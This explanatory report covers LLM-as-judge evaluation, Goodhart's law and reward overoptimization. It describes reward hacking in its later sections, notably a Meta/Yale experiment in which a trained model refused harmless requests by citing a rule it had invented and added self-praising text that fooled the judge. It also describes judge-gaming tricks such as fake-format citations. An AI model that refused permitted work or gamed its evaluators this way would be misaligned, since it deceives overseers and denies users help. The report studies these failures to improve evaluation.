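# When many AI developers optimize against one judge model

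## How one AI judge comes to score many developers' models

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or compares the outputs of other language models. Developers turned to such judges because many chatbot requests, such as those for a cover letter or advice about a rash, have no answer key that a program could check responses against, and human readers are slow and expensive. A judge model can evaluate thousands of answers overnight, and again after each product change.

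One judge often scores models from many competing developers. Public benchmarks usually specify a single judge because scores from different judges would not be comparable. When a high score brings users or sales, every developer on the benchmark gains by raising its score from that judge, and some changes that raise the score do not help users.

### What a judge receives and returns

A judge receives a prompt containing the user's request, one or more answers to it, and grading instructions. In pointwise judging, the judge scores a single answer. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked their judges for a whole number from 0 to 9, under rules that stressed precise instruction-following, helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness. Some of their judges returned the number immediately, while others, which they call reasoning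 judges, wrote out their thinking first.

Whole-number scores are coarse, so two answers of different quality may both get a 7. Liu and colleagues got finer scores by multiplying each possible score by the probability the judge model assigned to it, then adding up the results. If the judge assigns a 60 percent probability to a 7 and 40 percent to an 8, the answer scores 7.4.

A pointwise judge can also work through a checklist, called a rubric. The testing firm Artificial Analysis prints one such judge's prompt in full in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The prompt is for AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of office work in which a model reads a project's files and produces reports or spreadsheets. The judge receives the task instructions, one rubric item and the submitted work, and it returns pass or fail with a short reason. It doesn't receive the source files that the submission cites,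 so the prompt's rules have it grade a citation on whether it is present, specific and well formed, not on whether the source supports it. That rule is sensible for a judge that cannot open the source, and another rubric item may well catch a false figure, but an invented citation in the right format could pass this check.

The citation rule is a small example of judge error, the difference between a judge's score and a model's latent quality. Latent quality is how good the model really is for its users. Judge error is partly random, so the same judge may give the same answer a 6 today and a 7 tomorrow. It is also partly systematic, and a developer can learn the systematic part.

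In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one or declares a tie. AA-Briefcase uses this method for depth of analysis and presentation, which are hard to break into yes-or-no items. Pairwise judging takes more computation than pointwise judging, which scores each answer separately. Eight answers need only eight pointwise scores, but they form 28 pairs. Liu and colleagues used mainly pointwise judges in training for this reason.

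### From verdicts to a ranking

The simplest way to rank models from pairwise verdicts is to compare each with one fixed reference model and report how often it wins. Arena-Hard-Auto, an early benchmark of this type, used an older version of GPT-4 as the reference. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page, GPT-4 compared each model's answers to 500 prompts with the reference's answers on a five-level scale. Among 72 models, OpenAI's o1-mini ranked first with a score of 0.79 out of 1. The win rate depends heavily on the reference. If the reference is weak, all good models cluster near 100 percent, and the benchmark's designers have to find a stronger one. The creative-writing part of the successor, Arena-Hard-V2, uses Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as the reference.

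Other leaderboards let the models meet one another and use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every model a positive number, its strength *p*, and sets the probability that model A beats model B at

P(A beats B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B).

Suppose models A and B are compared 100 times and A wins 75. The strengths that make this record most likely are in the ratio 3 to 1, because 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. Leaderboards usually report strengths on the logarithmic Elo scale used in chess, where the gap between two players is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of their strengths. The gap between A and B is therefore 400 × log₁₀ 3, or about 191 points. A model with a lead of that size is expected to win three out of four comparisons.

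Strengths of 30 and 10 would fit the record just as well as 3 and 1, so the scale has no natural zero and the evaluator must choose a reference point. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis sets GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort to 1000. When there are dozens of models, software searches for the set of strengths that makes all the recorded wins and losses most probable. It can then rank two models that were never compared directly. Arena, a site that ranks models by its users' votes, has released the code it uses to do this for its leaderboards.

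A rating predicts how often a model will win in front of this judge against these opponents. The formula has no term for quality, and if the judge favors long answers, models that write them get higher ratings. An evaluator who knows about a bias can add a term for it to the formula and estimate its size along with the models' strengths. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site controls for style this way.

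### Benchmarks that name their judge

The table lists benchmarks whose judge is documented. Liu and colleagues report the default judge for Arena-Hard-V2, and EQ-Bench's leaderboard page listed its judge in May 2025. The other rows follow Artificial Analysis' documentation as of late November 2026.

| Benchmark | What the models do | Judge | Form of verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard-V2 | Answer hard prompts and creative-writing requests | GPT-4.1 (default) | Pairwise, against a baseline model |
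| EQ-Bench 3 | Handle emotionally difficult role-plays | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Pairwise |
| HealthBench | Reply in 5,000 health conversations | GPT-4.1 | Rubric score, adjusted for length |
| HealthBench Professional | Reply in 525 health conversations | GPT-5.4 (low reasoning) | Rubric score, adjusted for length |
| Code2Video-AA | Write web code that renders as video | Gemini 4 Argon | Pairwise |
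| AA-Briefcase v1.1, rubric items | Produce office deliverables | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Pass or fail |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1, analysis and presentation | Produce office deliverables | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash | Pairwise |

All of these judges come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose own models compete on such lists. GPT-4.1, released in 2025, now grades far stronger models. Evaluators have a reason to keep an old judge, because a new one could change every score and make the results no longer comparable with earlier ones.

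Some evaluators have moved from one judge to several. GDPval-AA, another Artificial Analysis benchmark of office work, replaced its single judge with a rotating panel of three on June 15, 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, an unofficial reference page. Artificial Analysis says it uses a panel for AA-Briefcase to reduce bias toward submissions from the judge's own model family. But AA-Briefcase assigns each rubric item to one of the three judges instead of having the panel vote. That judge scores the item for every developer's submission, so that results remain comparable.

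AI judges determine only part of a model's score on the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's main ranking, which combines nine benchmarks. Three of them, with 30 percent of the weight, rely on test suites or programmed checks. Three others, with 35 percent, use a language model to apply a rubric or compare submissions, in one case alongside ordinary software tests. Another, with 10 percent, uses a language model only to check whether an answer matches a known solution, which leaves far less room for subjective judgment.

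### Ranking, training and routing

A leaderboard judge scores finished models. A developer submits a model, the judge grades its answers to hundreds or thousands of prompts, and the public sees the result.

A judge can also supply the reward in training, where it influences the model much more directly. In Liu and colleagues' set-up, the model writes eight answers to the same request and the judge scores each one. The training algorithm compares each score with the average of the eight and adjusts the model to make the above-average answers more likely. In mathematics or programming, a program can often check the answer and provide the reward, but for an essay the algorithm has only the judge's score. The longest runs in the study took 1,200 steps with a batch size of 1,024, which comes to more than a million scored answers. In a run that long, a systematic error that hardly matters on a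 leaderboard of 500 prompts has many chances to shape the model.

The third use is routing, in which a system called a router decides which model answers each query, usually based on cost and speed as well as quality. *RouteJudge* (Lai, Hu and Ye, 2026) describes several designs. Some routers choose a model that did well on similar past queries. Others learn to predict each model's quality and cost from the query alone. Cascades try a cheap model first and call a stronger one if its answer looks poor. A judge's past scores can teach the router, before any model answers, which models tend to do well on which queries. A judge can also read the answers as they are produced and accept the first one that meets a threshold.

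Lai and colleagues point out that researchers often use automated judges to test routers also. If the same judge supplies both the training scores and the test scores, the test will not reveal the judge's systematic errors, because the router has learned the same errors.

The three uses can affect one another. A developer may train a model against a judge, rise on a leaderboard that uses the same judge or a similar one, and then receive queries from a router that relies on the leaderboard.

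### The expert orchestration proposal

In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) propose a market built on judges and routers. Several of them work at Martian, which develops model routers. They argue for what they call expert orchestration instead of ever-larger general-purpose models from a handful of firms. Thousands of specialized models already exist on public platforms, but few people use them because it takes effort to find the right one and switch to it. Under the proposal, judges would rate all these models on qualities that users care about. One judge might assess factual accuracy, another legality, another bias. A router would then use the ratings and the user's priorities to send each query to the most suitable model. A legal question would go to a legal model with up-to-date case law, and the user would see that it had been sent there.

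The economic argument is that, with routing, a company with a passable model for everything could no longer keep customers just because switching is a nuisance, and a small team could win traffic by being the best at one thing. Quirke and colleagues expect the company that runs such a system to publish leaderboards by field so that developers know what to aim at.

The scheme depends heavily on the judges, and the paper calls their independence and objectivity crucial. It also appeals to the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem, under which a majority of jurors is right more often than any one juror if each is right more often than not and their mistakes are independent. With three judges who are each right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right about 78 percent of the time. If all three make the same mistakes on the same answers, the majority is right only 70 percent of the time.

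Even if a judge is independent in both senses, with no tie to any developer and no mistakes in common with other judges, developers can still study its ratings, change their models and look at the new ratings. Quirke and colleagues do not analyze this loop, but they list "broader ecosystem dynamics", including effects on competition and innovation, among their open research directions.

The paper argues that because customers pay the orchestrating company for good routing, the company has a motive to keep its evaluations accurate and to distrust benchmarks whose questions have leaked into training data. That seems right for errors that customers notice, such as a contract clause that a court throws out, but it is much less convincing for errors they cannot detect, since those do not lose the company business. The paper also concedes that orchestration might become centralized, in which case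 a few judges would direct most of the traffic.

### Goodhart's law

The general worry is known in economics as Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. In a 1997 essay on the auditing of British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

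Suppose that, before anyone optimizes against a judge, careful answers tend to be longer than careless ones, and the judge scores longer answers somewhat higher. This bias does little harm, because length is real evidence of care. Then developers notice the bias and train their models to pad their answers. Length no longer tracks care, so the judge's scores reveal less about latent quality, even though the judge has not changed. The length adjustment in HealthBench's scoring guards against this, but someone has to notice a bias before they can adjust for it.

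The law describes a tendency but doesn't give its rate. If a judge's scores closely track underlying quality, the easiest way to raise them may be to build a better model, and competition for higher scores then benefits users. How much developers can raise a given judge's scores in other ways has to be measured.

### Arena's human votes

Much of the evidence on how developers behave under a shared score comes from Arena, a leaderboard that relies mostly on human votes rather than LLM judges. It was first called Chatbot Arena, then LMArena, and the company announced the current name on January 28, 2026. By June 2026, it had collected over 82 million votes (Arena, 2026). Arena's *How It Works* page explains that a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one before seeing the models' names. To rank the models, the site excludes votes cast while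 the names are visible and fits a Bradley-Terry model to the rest. It also tests unreleased models under codenames.

Arena's experience carries over to LLM judges only in part. Problems that come from having one public score, such as the temptation to enter many versions of a model, should be much the same whoever does the scoring. The scoring errors, however, are likely to differ. Arena's voters are a large and changing crowd that no developer can call on at will, while GPT-4.1 is a single model that any developer can query as often as its budget allows. A developer can therefore practice against the same judge that will later score its model. Arena's voters and LLM judges also disagree on which answers are better. Arena trained a reward model, which learns from past votes to score answers, and found that it predicted voters' choices 8 to 10 percent more accurately than leading LLM judges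 did.

On July 30, 2026, Arena (2026) introduced AutoEval, which uses that reward model to vote on a new entrant until enough people have voted. The site labels these automated scores and later updates them with human votes. In a test on models released after the reward model's training data ended, the automated ranking correlated with the human one at above 0.98.

Arena's leaderboard for agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, departs further from the voting method. Arena launched it in June 2026 with signals from real work sessions, such as whether users approve the result or have to correct the agent. One signal concerns failed computer commands. Arena previously used fixed rules to decide which failures were the agent's fault, but the rules flagged some correct tests as failures and missed some real errors. On October 12, an LLM judge replaced the rules and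 many models' scores changed, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

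## Why picking the top score also picks the judge's errors

Leaderboards, training algorithms and many routers favor whatever a judge scored highest. A high score can come from high quality, from an error in the entrant's favor, or from both, so winners' scores tend to overstate their quality even when the judge is unbiased across the whole field.

### Score as quality plus error

Write each entrant's score as

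score = latent quality + judge error.

Suppose that quality and error both follow normal distributions (bell curves) centered on zero, and that they are independent, so the judge's error doesn't depend on how good a model is. Spread here means standard deviation, and variance is the spread squared.

When two quantities are jointly normal, the best estimate of one from the other is a straight line. Its slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the known quantity. The covariance of quality and score is just the variance of quality, because the error is unrelated to quality. The variance of the score is the sum of the two variances. This gives

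expected quality = score × var(quality) / (var(quality) + var(error)).

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this formula to describe selection on a noisy reward. Statisticians call the fraction reliability. If reliability is 0.8, entrants that score 2 points above the mean are, on average, only 1.6 points above it in true quality.

If 100 models compete and their scores are normally distributed, the top score is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the judge's error has one of 0.5, scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.25), or 1.118, and the winner scores about 2.80 above the mean. Reliability is 1/1.25 = 0.8, so about 2.24 of those points come from quality. If the models are closer in quality, with a standard deviation of 0.25, the winner scores only about 1.40 above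 the mean with the same judge. Reliability falls to 0.0625/0.3125 = 0.2, so only about 0.28 points come from quality.

| | Rivals far apart | Rivals close together |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of quality | 1 | 0.25 |
| Spread of judge error | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Winner's expected score | 2.80 | 1.40 |
| Part due to quality | 2.24 | 0.28 |
| Part due to error | 0.56 | 1.12 |
| Expected quality of the best model | 2.51 | 0.63 |

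The closer the rivals are in quality, the more the judge's errors determine who gets the top score. Choosing the top scorer is still better than choosing at random. It achieves 89 percent of the possible gain in quality (2.24 out of 2.51) when the rivals are far apart and 45 percent when they are close together. In this model, that share always equals the correlation between score and quality, which is the square root of the score's reliability.

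Since the judge is the same in both columns, reliability cannot be a property of the judge alone. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) criticizes earlier work for treating it as one. If an evaluator checks a judge on a mix of weak and strong models, finds high reliability, and then uses the judge to rank ten nearly equal frontier models, the ranking will be much less reliable than the check suggested.

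### Choosing among answers to one prompt

Similar models usually give answers of similar quality to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested how well a judge chooses among such answers in best-of-n selection, where a system generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four answers from Llama models, three of them from the same 70-billion-parameter model. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg used quality labels released with the data as a proxy for true quality.

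Across all the answers, GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the labels, which teams often accept as good enough. Yet selecting answers by these scores captured only 21 percent of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. It found the best answer 31.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

Most of the agreement between GPT-5's scores and the labels came from differences between prompts, which made up 74 percent of the variance in the scores and 81 percent in the labels. Some prompts drew poor answers from every model, and GPT-5's scores and the labels both reflected this. That raises the overall correlation but doesn't help anyone choose between four answers to one prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two-thirds of the pairs tied.

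Landesberg then compared five judges on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The share captured is close to the within-prompt correlation for all five, as the normal model predicts. The overall correlation is higher every time and is easy to inflate. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt in the main test, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the similar answers apart.

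Pairwise judging helped in some conditions. On 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 which answer was better cut ties from 60 to 4 percent and raised the share captured from 21 to 61 percent, though 500 of the pairs were easy, which inflated both methods' results. In a stricter test with four answers and a fixed computing budget, pairwise judging did worse than pointwise judging.

Landesberg's result is about choosing between responses to the same prompt. Overall agreement can still be a suitable check for ranking whole models, because a leaderboard averages each model's scores over the same hundreds or thousands of prompts, and a weak signal from each prompt can add up to a strong one. But averaging removes only the random part of the judge's error.

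### Random and systematic error

Even with perfect grading, a benchmark score has some random error because the benchmark contains only a sample of the possible tasks. SWE-bench Verified uses programs, not an LLM judge, to check its 500 software tasks. If a model would solve 79 percent of all such tasks, its score on a sample of 500 has a standard error of about 1.8 points from the choice of tasks alone.

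Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much this luck inflates the top score. They repeatedly drew smaller sets of tasks from the benchmark, ranked the models again on each set, and measured how far the winner's score on the set exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then rescaled the excess to the benchmark's full size. On SWE-bench Verified, two of 173 models shared the lead at 79.2 percent, and the estimated inflation was 0.9 points. Seven of the 13 increases in the record during 2025 were smaller than that. Across 14 benchmarks, some scored by LLM judges, the estimate ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Using four times as many tasks halves this kind of error, but keeping the tasks secret does not reduce it.

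Adding more tasks does not reduce systematic error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a judge that fails 10 percent of good answers and passes 30 percent of bad ones. If 70 percent of a model's answers are good, its pass rate is 0.9 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 72 percent. A model with 60 percent good answers gets 66 percent. The judge shrinks the gap from 10 points to 6, but the better model still scores higher.

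If a rival with 65 percent good answers writes so smoothly that the judge passes half of its bad ones, along with 90 percent of its good ones, the rival's pass rate is 0.9 × 65 + 0.5 × 35 = 76 percent, and it beats the model with 70 percent good answers. Schultzberg (2026) makes the general point in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, which compares old and new versions of a product. A judge that is equally accurate on both versions only rescales the difference between them, but a judge that is more accurate on one can reverse it. When that happens, a larger test makes the wrong result more precise.

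An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct the pass rate for them. In this example, subtracting 30 points from the pass rate and dividing by 0.6 gives the first model's true rate of 70 percent. The same correction gives 77 percent for the smooth writer, which is 12 points too high, because the judge's error rates are different on that model's answers. The evaluator would have to measure the error rates separately for each model, and again when a model changes.

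The judge's scores alone cannot separate its errors from real differences in quality. If long answers score high, they may be better or the judge may be biased toward length, and the scores look the same either way. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that statistical corrections for such biases depend on the analyst's assumptions unless outside evidence can resolve the question. Bias toward the answer shown first is an exception, because an evaluator can swap the same two answers and see whether the verdict changes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping changed 32 percent of verdicts from the small model Qwen3-1.7B and 12 to 15 percent from the stronger MiniMax models. Harmless padding also influenced the stronger models, though less easily than it did the small one.

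Systematic error matters more once developers compete, because they can learn it. Suppose a judge adds 0.3 points to any answer with headings. While only some developers know this, they gain 0.3 points on everyone else, which is more than the spread in quality in the close field above. Once every developer knows, all scores rise together and the ranking is roughly what it would have been without the bias, but users get headings whether or not they want them. Wahi (2026) reports in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* that, over months of automated prompt optimization, the search exploited the judge's errors instead of averaging them out.

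### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The normal model describes one way a score and quality can diverge under selection. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

The worked example shows regressional Goodhart, in which anyone who selects on an imperfect measure also selects for its error. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) says it seems to be the easiest variant to beat, because an evaluator can use the reliability formula to discount high scores. The discount makes the winner's claimed lead more accurate, but if every entrant gets the same discount, the same model still wins.

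The damage from picking the top score depends on how often the judge makes very large errors. Suppose one model in 100 triggers a flaw in the judge that adds 10 points. Among 100 entrants, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one triggers it, and that model will almost certainly win, whatever its quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, which is how likely extreme errors are. The paper distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimizing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. If the errors are normally distributed, however, quality keeps rising with the score. A few large, exploitable flaws could therefore matter more than a judge's average accuracy.

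Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes entrants into a range where the score no longer relates to quality as it did before. A judge's preference for longer answers may be sound between 100 and 800 words, where people checked it, but wrong at 4,000 words. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two causes. The measure may rest on a rule that was always too simple, or conditions may change past some threshold, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design limit. An evaluator cannot correct for this error in advance because nobody has yet seen answers from the new range.

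In causal Goodhart, someone changes a feature that is correlated with quality but doesn't cause it. Careful reports usually contain citations, so a judge can reasonably treat citations as a sign of care. But a developer can train a model to add citations without checking any facts, which raises its score without making its reports more careful. A judge that grades only the form of citations, as in AA-Briefcase, is vulnerable to this.

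Adversarial Goodhart requires someone whose goals differ from the evaluator's. For example, a developer might have its model end every answer by assuring the judge that the answer meets all requirements. Manheim and Garrabrant also model a subtler case. A developer wants its model to recommend the company's paid products, so it looks for versions in which heavy promotion coincides with judge errors in the model's favor. Promotion and judge error are unrelated across all possible models, but they go together among those that win on the judge's score, so the leaderboard selects for promotion.

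The incentive to score well can also create the problem. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones. Developers would have little reason to study which answers GPT-4.1 scores highly if they gained nothing from high scores.

### Several developers at once

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) moves the analysis to several optimizers that share one environment. It uses toy models and examples but no experiments.

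One of its failure modes, accidental steering, fits a shared judge well. No participant alone can push a measure outside the range in which it works, but together they can, and further gains on the measure then do harm. In Manheim's example, fishing fleets each take a tolerable catch from their own region until the whole population collapses. Similarly, if a judge favors length and each new model's answers are 10 percent longer than the current leader's, answers will be 2.6 times as long after ten releases, although no developer made a large change.

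Other failure modes fit this case less closely. In coordination failures, participants waste resources competing for a prize they could have shared, as when scientists spend time on grant applications instead of research. Input spoofing means feeding false evidence to a system that learns, such as fake reviews on a rating site. It threatens Arena's votes, and a reward model trained on them, more than a judge that no longer learns. Goal co-option means taking control of the scoring system itself, for example by altering its stored labels.

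Manheim also passes on a warning from the researcher Anders Sandberg that older and slower systems are easier to exploit, and get even easier as people discover new methods. Evaluators who keep an old judge so that scores stay comparable accept this risk.

### Overoptimization curves

In 2022, Gao and colleagues used models from the GPT-3 family to measure how quality changes with continued optimization against a fixed reward model. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold-standard judge. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against each small reward model, using best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and had the gold-standard judge score the results.

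The small model's score kept rising. The gold-standard score rose, peaked and then fell. To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n it equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 0.64 for four answers and 10 for 60,000. With *d* as the square root of the divergence, the gold-standard score *R* followed

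best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d).

Here α stands for the initial benefit of optimization and β for the damage that builds up. The best-of-n curve peaks at *d* = α/2β, where it reaches α²/4β, so halving β doubles both the safe distance and the best achievable score. In the experiments, β shrank steadily as the reward model grew. More training labels also helped, but only above about 2,000. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

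Regressional Goodhart alone cannot explain the fall, because under the normal model the gold-standard score would keep rising, but more slowly than the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. They thought their models were too weak to use adversarial strategies, and warned that the curves might not hold for more capable models.

Later work has confirmed and explained the early part of the curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) models optimization as choosing among normal draws with noisy feedback, much like the contest between 100 models above. It proves that the gain in quality can grow no faster than the square root of the KL divergence. The number of comparisons used to train the reward model sets a second limit, which grows with the square root of the logarithm of that number. Increasing the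 comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises this square-root term by only about 40 percent. In experiments over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter gold-standard judge, the formula fitted the peak scores well, though a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well for the smallest reward model.

Quality does not always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a judge that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so selection does no harm. That paper cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which quality may also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), summarizes the same analysis as showing that a rise followed by a fall is inevitable for a broad class of methods. Any such result must depend on assumptions about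 the judge's error, since a constant error does no harm.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) extended the experiments to LLM judges that give verdicts in text. The judges compared stories by a model in training, and a larger judge served as the gold standard. On a fixed set of human-written stories, judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold standard more often than judges that answered immediately. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, training with the judge that answered immediately produced the better story-writing model. In one run with a reasoning judge, the model's gold-standard rating peaked at 803 Elo points and then fell to 501.

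In 2022, Gao and colleagues found that language models of two sizes peaked at almost the same divergence. Size made more difference in Raychev and colleagues' runs with a reasoning judge, where a writer with 4 billion parameters peaked around step 320 and one with 8 billion around step 130. This could mean that stronger models find a judge's weaknesses sooner. However, all the models in that study, including the gold-standard judge, came from one family. When a different judge from that family compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose those trained with the immediate-answer judges only 42 times, so their advantage may partly depend on which model served as the gold standard.

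## How training against a judge finds its weaknesses

Best-of-n selection can only choose among answers that a model already writes, while training makes the high-scoring answers more common. A model can therefore learn to regularly write answers that exploit a flaw in the judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reward hacking as training that raises the bias in a judge's score while true quality stops improving or falls.

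In March 2026, Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale published an experiment in which the gold-standard judge turned out to have the same weakness as the judges under study.

### The Meta and Yale experiment

The gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that shows its reasoning and has downloadable weights. The smaller judges were Qwen3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, trained on about 164,000 answers that gpt-oss-120b had scored. Because gpt-oss-120b both scored the training answers and checked the results, the same definition of quality applied throughout.

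Some of the small judges learned to give a score immediately. The others, the reasoning judges, learned through distillation to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for matching its scores, but this mostly taught them to finish their verdicts in the right format.

Each judge then supplied the reward for training three small models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, on about 117,000 requests that were not in the judges' own training data. At intervals, both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b scored the models' answers to 1,000 other requests.

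The judges that scored immediately led to ordinary reward hacking. Most models eventually received a 9, the highest possible score, from the judge they trained against, but gpt-oss-120b's scores for the same answers rose for a while and then fell, much like the overoptimization curves that Gao and colleagues drew in 2022. With larger judges, these scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge. Liu and colleagues also tried penalizing models for drifting from their original behavior, but none of the four penalty strengths they tested prevented the fall.

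Training against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges looked much better. The models again received nearly the highest possible scores from the training judge, but this time their scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

Liu and colleagues then inspected 100 answers from the Llama model trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, and all of them followed the same pattern. The model refused harmless requests, such as one for a short essay on good habits, citing a rule it had made up. It then added text praising the refusal, formatted to look separate from the answer. This pattern was highly effective on gpt-oss-120b.

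The judge already had instructions to watch for answers crafted to get a high score and rate them very poor. The researchers rewrote the instructions several times to target this particular trick, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

The result exposes a limit in a common test for reward hacking. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge from another model family and treats a widening gap as the sign of hacking. A fixed bias in either judge would shift all of its scores up or down, but it could not make one judge's scores fall while the other's rise, so a widening gap is good evidence of hacking. The lack of a gap is much weaker evidence that no hacking occurred, because two judges with the same weakness will give the same wrong scores. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, only reading the answers revealed the problem.

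### Why agreement on a test set was a poor guide

Before using a judge, developers usually check how well it agrees with people or with a stronger model on a fixed set of answers. Liu and colleagues measured this agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The table shows the results alongside what happened in training.

| Training judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b's scores during training |
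|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate score | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, immediate score, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, without distillation | 85.1 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, without distillation | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, with distillation | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, with distillation | 89.3 | Kept rising |

A developer could not have predicted these training results from the middle column. The judge with the highest agreement, a 14-billion-parameter model with a rubric for each request, still led to ordinary reward hacking. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differ by less than a point, yet training against them had opposite results. Where gpt-oss-120b's scores kept rising, the high scores came from deceptive answers.

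One reason is that a fixed test uses answers written before training starts. It shows which of those answers a judge gets wrong, but not which errors the model in training will come across. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied this second question with mathematics problems, where a program could check every verdict. They listed 14 known types of worthless answer, such as stray punctuation or a bare claim to be correct, and measured how often each of several judges accepted them. For each type they then calculated its exposure, the number of times per training step that it should earn a reward:

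exposure = answers per step × share of answers of this type × share of those the judge accepts.

The runs used 256 answers per step. If 4 percent of them belong to a type the judge accepts 60 percent of the time, that type earns about six rewards per step. Another type might fool the judge every time, but if the model writes it only once in 10,000 answers, it earns a reward about once every 39 steps. Training is much more likely to pick up the first type.

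The study's 1.5-billion-parameter model almost never wrote such answers unprompted. Only 19 of its 174,760 trial answers fell into any of the 14 types. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the worthless answers in its earlier training data, some types more often than others. The model then learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the main runs. In all 12, the first type to take hold was the one the model had been most exposed to, but it was the type the judge accepted most often in only six.

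A more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. One judge was right on 97.9 percent of the model's ordinary answers, and a closely related judge was right on 93.3 percent. On hard problems, the model learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three training runs, but it learned to exploit the less accurate judge in only one run. This happened because the more accurate judge accepted more of the worthless answers that the model happened to write.

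The difficulty of the problems mattered as well. As in Liu and colleagues' set-up, the training method compares each of eight answers with the group's average, and it measures the difference in standard deviations. If the judge accepts a share *q* of the eight, each accepted answer gets a weight of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q).

When the judge accepts only one of the eight answers, that answer gets a weight of about 2.5. When it accepts five, each gets about 0.7. On a hard problem, the only answer the judge accepts may be a worthless one, and training then strongly reinforces it. In the main runs, exploitation occurred only on hard problems. Developers who train a model on tasks at the edge of its ability, where it can learn the most, may therefore also make it most likely to learn from the judge's errors.

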